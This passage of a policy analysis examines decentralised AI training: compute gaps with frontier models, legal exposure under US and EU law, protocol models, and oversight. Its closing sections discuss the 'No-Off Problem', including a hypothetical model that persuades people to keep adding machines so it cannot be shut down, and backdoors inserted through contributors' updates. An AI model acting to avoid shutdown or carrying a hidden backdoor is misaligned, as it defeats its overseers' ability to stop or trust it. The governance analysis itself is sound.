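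Zhang and colleagues trained a third, 9-billion-parameter model with the same method, and it scored 57.3 on that science test. But they built it from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which had been trained on 36 trillion tokens and already scored 55.1. Most of the larger model's ability therefore came from a company's open release, so it doesn't count as a model trained from scratch. The result shows why a group with a few dozen chips would prefer to start from existing weights whenever it legally can.

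After pretraining, Covenant AI fine-tuned a chat version on one central system. This version followed instructions better than K2's chat model (64.7% against 45.5%) and solved more competition mathematics problems (26.3% against 19.1%). It did worse on grade-school word problems (63.9% against 79.0%) and on two tests of reasoning over several steps.

None of these tests resembles the work companies now buy strong open-weight models to do, such as changing a large program or using other software for hours. Llama 2 and K2 are reasonable comparisons for judging the training method, but neither is an adequate replacement for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

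### The size of the gap

The speed of Covenant AI's network follows from the settings of its run. In each round, an average of 16.9 participants took 30 steps, with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each step. That makes about 199 million tokens. A round took 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of exchange, so the network processed about 157,000 tokens per second:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × 157,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second

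At this speed, the whole run takes about 81 days. The table shows how long the same network would need for larger ones.

| Target | Operations | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Time on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B | 2.7 × 10^24 | 6 | 1.3 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, main run | 9.7 × 10^24 | 20 | 4.5 years |
| State-law threshold | 10^26 | 210 | 47 years |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated this network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centres. The settings of the finished run imply a speed 13 times lower, which widens the gap to more than 4,000 times. The earlier estimate may have used the chips' peak speed. Epoch AI's comparison of finished models is less affected by the difference between peak and actual speed, and it found that the largest distributed runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than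 frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

Marin is the most instructive of the three targets because it is an open research project that began at Stanford, not a large company's product. In August 2026 it started training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan to train the model for about three months on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the chips were a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December.

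Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each and needs about 2.7 × 10^24 operations in total. With these chips, in ordinary racks, a single donor provided nearly six times the compute of the largest distributed run. The project publishes its code, data recipe and failed experiments as it goes. A group that wants an open model and can find such a donor can train a larger model centrally than it could with distributed training, in about the same time.

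Finishing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run in 100 days would take about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, or 128 times what Pluralis-8B's contributors provided. Even if the larger network lost no efficiency, it would need about 42,000 contributors with similar home computers.

### What the growth rate implies

Distributed training has grown quickly from a very low base. Epoch AI found that the largest runs' compute had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, and put the growth at about 20-fold a year. Frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If distributed compute grows by a factor g each year and the target by a factor h, a gap of G closes in:

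years = ln G ÷ ln(g ÷ h)

For a gap of 200, which is roughly the distance from Covenant-72B to 10^26 operations:

- if the target stands still, ln 200 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 1.8 years;
- if the target grows fivefold a year, ln 200 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 3.8 years.

Counting from Covenant-72B's release, distributed runs would reach 10^26 operations around the end of 2027. If the target keeps growing, they would catch up with it around the start of 2030. By the same formula, closing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 20-fold lead would take 1.0 years if the target stays fixed and 2.2 years if it grows.

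These dates are too precise to use as forecasts, mainly because the growth rate is so uncertain. A 600,000-fold increase over five or six years averages 9 to 14-fold a year, so Epoch AI's figure of 20-fold a year presumably comes from a line fitted through many runs. More recent growth looks slower still. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 15 months later, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate, a fixed 200-fold gap would take 3.3 years to close, and the gap wouldn't narrow at all if the target also grew fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they show how much the estimate depends on which runs one counts.

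The next large run may be delayed. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) describes a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. Covenant AI, the team that built the training system, had just left the network after a dispute over its governance. If every parameter were active and the model trained on only as many tokens as Covenant-72B, the run would need 6.6 × 10^24 operations, or about three years' work at the earlier speed. The plan therefore depends on attracting many more machines.

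Epoch AI looked at three possible limits on the number of machines:

- **Volunteers.** Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run but only a fifth of 10^26.
- **Paid participants.** The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI would pay for a one-gigawatt site, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations.
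- **Idle chips.** The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips in late 2025, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. Some of the rest stand idle for long periods.

The comparison with volunteers seems the most relevant to a fallback that nobody profits from. Bitcoin miners bought their equipment because it earns coins they can sell at once. A share in an open model has no obvious value, since anyone can copy the weights. Bitcoin's specialised chips also can't train models. Owners of idle AI chips can rent them out, so a distributed project has to outbid other customers or persuade owners to donate.

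From these limits, Epoch AI concludes that distributed runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute, and that fast growth could last three to six years. But runs growing 20-fold a year would reach those sizes in 1.3 to 2.8 years, so growth would have to slow down to last as long as Epoch AI estimates. Either way, Epoch AI expects distributed runs to stay below the frontier for the rest of the decade.

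A distributed run would also produce a worse model than a centralized run using the same compute. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation suggests that a network of 10,000 separate workers needs six times the compute of a central cluster to match its results. If so, the 200-fold gap becomes 1,200-fold, and the two projections lengthen to 2.4 and 5.1 years.

### Better models from less compute

Strong models may need less compute than people assumed, which is good news for distributed training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic stated that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25. A distributed project can therefore hope to produce a useful model without a run of 10^27 operations.

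But Anthropic reached those results with unpublished methods. A volunteer network using the same number of operations and 2024 methods would produce a much weaker model. The statement thus implies that a competitor needs fewer chips, but that knowing how to use them matters more.

Some of that knowledge is public. Hall reports that Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe trained 3.6 times faster in practice than the project's older recipe, in which every parameter was active. The theoretical gain was 6.7 times. Covenant-72B used the older type of design. If its organisers had gained as much from switching, their 4.8 × 10^23 operations would have been equivalent to about 1.7 × 10^24 with the older design. Marin has also learned to use small runs to predict the loss of runs 300 times larger to within 0.2%, which lets a group test a design before committing months of donated computing to it.

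Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train over slow links, though. With Covenant-72B's method, each participant would need 8.6 terabytes of memory to train a model of Marin's size, which would take about six of the machines that Covenant-72B's participants used.

A smaller model of this kind would fit. Marin is finishing one with 67 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active. But communication would then take longer than computation, because each token needs about 1/36 of the computation that Covenant-72B needed, while the updates are almost as large. A round with the same number of tokens would take about 33 seconds to compute and 70 seconds to exchange, so the chips would be idle two-thirds of the time. Participants could train alone for longer between exchanges, but this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. A distributed project can therefore expect only part of the 3.6-fold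 gain.

More efficient methods and chips let distributed runs reach a fixed level of ability sooner, which is why Epoch AI expects those runs not to trail very far behind. These improvements do much less to narrow the gap with the best open-weight model, because its developer can also adopt them in its next release.

### What participants can't supply by adding machines

Compute estimates leave out several ingredients of a strong model, and a shortage of open releases would make some of them scarcer.

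Training data is the simplest point of comparison. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all from public web text, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion. A distributed project could use the same public collections as Marin, whose 18 trillion tokens include scientific text, code and examples of AI agents performing tasks. But it could not easily obtain the private data that companies buy or collect from their users.

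Distributed training suits reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, better than it suits pretraining. Most of the work is generating practice answers for a scoring system to mark. A machine can do that with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so slow connections between machines matter less. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, participants generated answers on more than 800 machines, which together used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

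However, INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster. The success of distributed reinforcement learning is thus a reason to expect good derivative models as long as strong base models are available. Reinforcement learning would help less if a group had to start from a base model like Covenant-72B. A weak model rarely produces good answers to hard problems, so there is little to reward.

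Distillation has the same dependence. A new model can learn a great deal from a stronger teacher, and even Covenant-72B used some synthetic text, written by other models, in the last phase of its training. If open releases stopped, existing open-weight models could still serve as teachers, and they would be good enough to bring a small model up to the standard of 2026. To go further, a project would need a newer teacher, but the newer models would be closed, and their terms of service typically forbid such training.

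Unpublished methods are harder to assess, but Marin's experience gives some idea of the work involved. Its team trained four small models before the main run, noticed an abnormality in their gradients, and changed the loss calculation to keep the large model from failing. Huxiu reports that these tests took only about 1% of the total compute. They also required experienced staff, whom a distributed project needs as much as it needs chips. Marin has ten full-time employees.

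### What a model of this size could do

Covenant-72B would be adequate for many short, routine tasks. A company could fine-tune it to sort customer messages, pull names and dates out of forms or draft simple replies, with a person checking the results. A public body could adapt it to local terminology. The organisers also published saved versions from throughout the training run under a permissive licence, so outside researchers can study how the model's abilities developed.

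The model trained in the distributed run could not replace a leading open-weight model. Its chat version handles at most 8,192 tokens at once, or roughly 6,000 English words, so it can't process a large program or a long contract. It gets more than a third of grade-school word problems wrong, so it is unsuitable for accounting, engineering calculations and most unsupervised work. A security team analysing a break-in, as Hugging Face did in July, would need a much stronger model.

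Covenant-72B is also inefficient to run. It uses all 72 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion. Covenant-72B therefore needs about 50% more computation per token and gives far weaker answers, although it fits on a much smaller machine.

For many users, a smaller model trained for longer would make more sense. Alibaba used about 3.7 × 10^23 operations to train Qwen3-1.7B, somewhat less than Covenant-72B required. The Qwen model scored 55.1 on the harder science test in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and Covenant-72B scored 56.8 in Lidin and colleagues' own. The two teams may have run the test differently, and Covenant-72B was clearly ahead on easier science questions. But a model with 1.7 billion parameters runs on an ordinary laptop. A distributed project that aimed for everyday usefulness might do well to train a similarly small model, if it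 could find enough text.

The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), which draws on 36 interviews, finds that alternatives to concentrated AI do not need to match the frontier. This is fair for routine tasks, but a distributed model also has to compete with open weights that people have already downloaded, which are free, much stronger and impossible to recall. Someone who may lawfully use Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo has no practical reason to use Covenant-72B, even if those two models never get successors.

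In December 2026, distributed training therefore failed the third check, because it could not produce a model comparable with the best open one still available. That could change for a user whom the law bars from using the strong existing weights, or for one who needs a model with a fully documented history. For general use, a distributed run would probably need methods as good as DeepSeek's and about 10^25 operations, some 20 times the compute of the largest such run so far.

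## Checking whether the same restrictions would reach a distributed run

The fourth check is whether a distributed project would be lawful if it found the computing power it needs. Suppose a charitable foundation in California coordinates a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, about 40 times as many as Covenant-72B used. The run has 40 contributors, most in the United States and the rest in Germany and China. Each contributor holds a full copy of the model, and the foundation plans to publish the weights on Hugging Face.

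A distributed run would be legal in December 2026, as long as no contributor was under sanctions or on the Entity List. No American law in force forbids such a run, and European law imposes duties on it but doesn't require permission. Some measures under discussion would change that.

| Measure | Effect on this run | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's import ban (proposed) | Americans probably could not use updates from China | Where the contributors are |
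| Sanctions on a Chinese developer (possible) | None, unless that developer takes part | Who the contributors are |
| State frontier-model laws | None | Training compute below 10^26 |
| An export control on capable published weights (not yet written) | The foundation would need a licence to publish | What the model can do |
| A federal power to block unsafe releases (proposed) | The government could stop publication, unless the law exempted small developers | What the model can do, and who the developer is |
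| EU AI Act | The full duties for powerful models | Training compute above 10^25, and availability in Europe |

### Contributors in China

A rule about Chinese origin would not affect a run that started from random weights and had no Chinese participants. But if the foundation started from Qwen to save money, or trained on text generated by Qwen, a broad clause on derivative models could cover the result.

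The import ban becomes a problem if the run has Chinese contributors. Updates computed in Shanghai are arguably AI technology produced in China, and American machines would download them every round. Averaging then mixes them with everyone else's updates, so the foundation could not remove them later. If the contributor were a Chinese company or university, the bill's ban on joint research would be a more direct obstacle.

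The Entity List also matters more for a distributed run than for downloads. An American who downloads Zhipu's model sends Zhipu nothing, but a contributor to a distributed run receives the combined model as well as sending updates. If Zhipu took part, the foundation might therefore need a licence to send it unpublished weights.

Paying contributors adds a sanctions risk. The Treasury can fine an American organisation for dealing with a sanctioned party even if it did not know who the party was, and an open network may know its participants only by their cryptocurrency addresses. Publishing everything would not remove this risk. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*, a guide for researchers, warns that sanctions can still restrict an activity when export controls do not cover the information involved.

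### Rules on publication and on frontier developers

A rule against publishing capable weights would bind the foundation like any other developer. It would also bind each American contributor, because each has a complete copy to upload. A contributor in Germany could still publish the model if German and EU law allowed it.

Testing the model before release would be difficult in runs that use Gauntlet, the checking system behind Covenant-72B, because participants' updates are public. Anyone with the starting weights and all the updates used could rebuild the model as it stood on any day of the run. A test at the end would come too late, so lawmakers would have to require tests during training or make the project keep its updates private.

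The state laws raise a different problem, which would appear only in a run five times larger. Suppose the 40 contributors shared a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally. Each would have done:

1.2 × 10^26 ÷ 40 = 3 × 10^24 operations

No contributor alone would be near the threshold, and the foundation might own no chips. AGORA's copy of the California law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The foundation clearly initiated the training. It is less certain that it "used" its contributors' chips, but a court would probably decide that it did, since it directed their work.

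New York's law is clearer than California's because it defines "person". The definition, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert", so a court could treat the whole run as one developer. Pozza and colleagues note that the law also covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a few contributors there might be enough to bring the run under it.

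The heavier duties depend on revenue above $500 million, which a charitable foundation is unlikely to have. Under the California law, a rich contributor's revenue would count only if the contributor controlled the foundation or the two were under common control. It is unclear whether New York would add up the revenues of a group acting in concert. California's technology department must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them. Distributed runs would be a good case for the department to examine.

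### The European duties

The EU AI Act already applies to distributed runs of modest size. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the European Commission generally treats a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations as a general-purpose model. Covenant-72B used more than that, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B used less. Because Europeans can download Covenant-72B, its provider probably has to publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

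Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only if the weights are public and the provider does not make money from the model. The signs of making money listed in the guidelines mostly concern charges to users, advertising and the use of personal data. Paying contributors in tokens would therefore probably not disqualify a model from the exemption, although the guidelines do not seem to have been written with this arrangement in mind.

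The exemption does not apply to runs above 10^25 operations. The foundation would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run would exceed this threshold, and secure the model against theft, in addition to the testing and reporting duties described earlier. A project with a handful of staff would find this burdensome.

### Who could be held responsible

No court appears to have decided who is responsible for a model that many independent parties trained together. The European guidelines come closest to an answer. Under them, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. A loose group of volunteers could also count as a provider, because the Act's definition, quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), includes any "other body" that develops a model and releases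 it under its own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Data-protection law offers a close comparison. In federated learning, people's devices train a shared model on the data they hold and send back only updates. *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning* (2020) concludes that the company running such a system is responsible under European privacy law both for deciding how to use the data and for processing it. The company tells the devices to train, combines their updates and sends out the new model. The coordinator of a distributed run does the same things, so it is the natural party to hold responsible.

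Contributors are harder to blame because each supplies a small part of the computation and may have no say in the data or the design. However, a contributor who uploads the finished weights is a publisher and would have to obey any rule on publication. Someone who knowingly helped an illegal run could also be liable under ordinary rules on conspiracy or assisting a crime.

Token holders have more reason to worry, though the relevant cases come from finance. In 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by its token holders' votes. The judge treated it as an association that a regulator could sue, but nobody had appeared to defend it. The following year another federal judge in the state let a lawsuit proceed against Lido DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and three investment firms that allegedly helped run it. The plaintiff argued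 that the firms were partners in Lido DAO and so personally liable for its debts.

A partnership is a business that its owners run for profit. That description fits people who own shares in a model and vote on how to sell access to it much better than it fits volunteers who give a model away, so the payments meant to attract contributors could also make them liable.

People who only published the training code are probably safe. Describing DiLoCo did not make Google DeepMind's researchers the trainers of Covenant-72B. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Treasury could not sanction unchangeable programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that obscures cryptocurrency payments, because nobody could own or control them. The ruling doesn't protect people who operate a network or profit from it, and many people who write the code do both.

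Under the European guidelines, a website that hosts the finished file does not become the model's provider, although an authority could still order the website to remove the file. Companies that build products on the model face more legal risk. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in 2024 that liability generally falls on whoever deploys an AI system, who may then have a claim against the company that trained it. With a distributed model, there may be no such company, or only a foundation with no money, and a cautious business might prefer a model from Amazon for that reason alone.

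Proposals for new duties tend to assume that a company is in charge. For instance, the Tech Policy Press contributor who wants the government's risk review to cover open models would require "companies developing an AI model" to reduce its risks whether or not they publish the weights. A law worded that way would not clearly apply to 40 unrelated contributors to a training run unless it defined the developer as broadly as New York's does.

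### Sending weights abroad during training

The foundation sends the model to Germany and China long before it publishes anything, so it can't yet rely on having published the weights. Giving a foreign contributor a complete copy is very likely an export of technology. According to Harvard Law Review, giving staff direct access to a model's weights is probably a release.

A single compressed update is harder to classify. It lists changes to some of the weights and is useless without the rest of the model, but the contributor receiving it already has the rest. BIS does not appear to have published guidance on updates or on partial sets of weights.

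BIS does not enforce its 2025 control on model weights, so the foundation would normally need a licence to export to Germany only if a particular recipient or use raised concern, or if BIS told it by letter that it needed one.

The weights can also fall outside the export regulations before publication if the researchers intend to publish them. Section 734.8 of BIS's regulations excludes technology and software that arise during fundamental research and are "intended to be published". Fundamental research here means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely, and on which they have accepted no limits for commercial or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the work qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it.

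Because the exclusion covers what arises during the research, it could apply to the half-trained weights in every round. The foundation would have a good case for the exclusion if it had announced from the start that it would publish everything, while a start-up that had not decided whether to sell the model would have a weaker one. Once a developer decides to keep its results proprietary, the regulations cover them again.

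The exclusion for published material also allows some sharing before publication. Under section 734.7, as posted on the government's eCFR site, an author can send a dataset, an algorithm or another "representation of knowledge" to foreign co-authors, or to researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if it is accepted for publication. This might cover a university in Munich that helps design the run, but it is a poor fit for someone there who rents out a spare machine and never reads the results.

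Rules about Chinese contributors could conflict with the research exclusion. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns that accepting restrictions on foreign nationals brings a project under export controls. Guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) likewise requires that the team has accepted no citizenship-based limits on its members. If a sponsor made the foundation bar Chinese citizens, the foundation could lose the exclusion and have to check whether its transfers to everyone else needed licences. A rule the foundation chose itself might be treated differently, but it should ask a lawyer before adopting one.

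The exclusion would also help against a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, because most of BIS's licence requirements apply only to items the regulations cover. An American coordinator would probably stop sending updates abroad while its lawyers argued that the exclusion applied. The German contributors would still have complete copies and could continue without the coordinator. To put a lasting control on capable weights, Commerce would probably have to change both the research exclusion and the one for published material.

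### A model that nobody holds in full

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, calls Pluralis's design a "protocol model". No participant ever holds all the layers, and the network keeps spare copies of each layer in case machines drop out. Contributors earn credentials in proportion to the computing they supply. Holders can use these credentials to send requests to the model, or sell that access to others. The machines answer each request together, passing it from layer to layer.

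Long requires that extracting a usable copy take more computing than training the model from scratch, so that the credentials stay valuable. This protects a large model much better than a small one. At the rental prices assumed earlier, repeating the work of Pluralis-8B's contributors on a chip cluster would cost about $42,000, while a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model | Protocol model |
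|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full weights | Anyone who downloads them | The developer | Nobody |
| Who can use it | Anyone with suitable hardware | The developer's customers | People with credentials |
| Who can change it | Anyone, in their own copy | The developer | The participants, under shared rules |
| Who can switch it off | Nobody can recall the copies | The developer | Enough participants acting together |

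Users of a protocol model could not keep or modify their own copy, so it resembles a closed model with many owners. It is not an open-weight model, even if its code and training data are public. Someone who lost access to Kimi and switched to a protocol model would still depend on an outside supplier.

The design also changes which laws apply. A ban on publishing weights would not cover the model, because nobody publishes its weights. But because the developers intend to keep the weights secret, neither the exclusion for published technology nor the one for research would apply. Every transfer of layers to a foreign machine could raise an export question for as long as the network ran. BIS's 2025 rule covered only closed models, as Just Security points out, so a similar future control could require licences for a large protocol model but not for an open one. In Europe, the model would fail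 both conditions for the open-source exemption, because its weights are secret and its owners charge for access.

This is still mostly a plan. Snewin explains that in the public run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model, Pluralis's engineers wanted to be able to load the saved stages into ordinary central software for testing and fine-tuning, which an organiser can do only if it has the full weights.

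### Who could test, pause or correct the model

Governments can regulate the developer of a closed model, and a large open-weight model still needs a data centre to serve many users. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan worry that a true peer-to-peer network could train and serve a model without a developer to regulate or a data centre, leaving no obvious party to hold accountable or order to stop.

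They use "decentralised" only for runs without a central coordinator, and in mid-2025 they found that no training system had fully achieved this. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have not changed that, since both depended on organisers who could have paused the run. The concern is that such projects aim to eventually run without a central coordinator.

Long also takes this worry seriously and calls it the "No-Off Problem". A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but stopping a protocol model would require most participants to leave at about the same time, because the model keeps working as long as the remaining machines hold all its layers. Participants earning money from it would be reluctant to leave, and new ones might replace those who did. In the worst case Long considers, a model able to influence people could persuade them to keep adding machines.

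Long nevertheless argues that protocol models would reduce the overall risk:

- Everyone could see the training data and methods, whereas laboratories keep theirs secret.
- Nobody could take a private copy and strip out its safeguards, because changes would need the participants' agreement.
- Schools and businesses would not all depend on models whose values a few companies had chosen in private.
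- People in countries without a frontier laboratory could own part of a model and help to govern it, instead of living with rules that foreign governments chose.

The second point is an advantage over open weights, if the design works. It doesn't apply to a run like Covenant-72B's, which ends with an ordinary download that anyone can modify. The point about transparency is weaker than Long suggests, because published training data can't rule out a backdoor that a contributor inserted through its updates, and outside researchers couldn't examine weights that nobody is allowed to assemble.

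The safety argument is also in tension with the No-Off Problem. To refuse a dangerous modification, participants need a way to make binding decisions, and a government could order whoever makes those decisions to comply with the restrictions. A network with no such body would be harder to regulate, but it would also have no one to protect the safeguards. Long's argument therefore works best for a network with strong governance, which would also require the fewest new laws to regulate.

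Kryś and colleagues recommend measuring how much risk decentralised AI adds to what other models already pose, without judging whether it is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defences improve. They also think it could train on private data that central training can't easily get, such as records from cars, because the owners might agree if the data never left their control or their country. The case for waiting to intervene is strong while distributed models remain far weaker than existing open-weight models.

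### Proposals for oversight

Most proposals for overseeing AI training rely on computing power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) gives the reasons: chips can be detected and counted, a few companies supply them, and governments can deny them to particular buyers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes legally requiring companies that rent out computing power to help regulators, both by keeping their systems secure and by acting as intermediaries. This requirement could reach many contributors to a run like Covenant-72B's, since few people own a machine with eight data-centre chips, but it would not reach home computers.

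Other proposals include identity checks on large customers, information sharing between cloud companies, and monitoring built into the chips. Kryś and colleagues think work on identity checks is moving too slowly. They still expect export controls on chips to matter, because training with less communication does not reduce the computation a model needs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a more pessimistic forecast, that regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It also cites Mueller's argument that governing AI computing would require total control of distributed computing in general, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that distributed projects set a minimum size for the models that rules enforced through big data centres can affect.

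Regulators could easily find the organisers of an open run, because a project that needs thousands of strangers has to advertise for them, publish its software and tell them where to connect. They would therefore not have to watch every computer, as Mueller assumes they would. They would find it much harder to stop contributors in a country whose government approved of the project.
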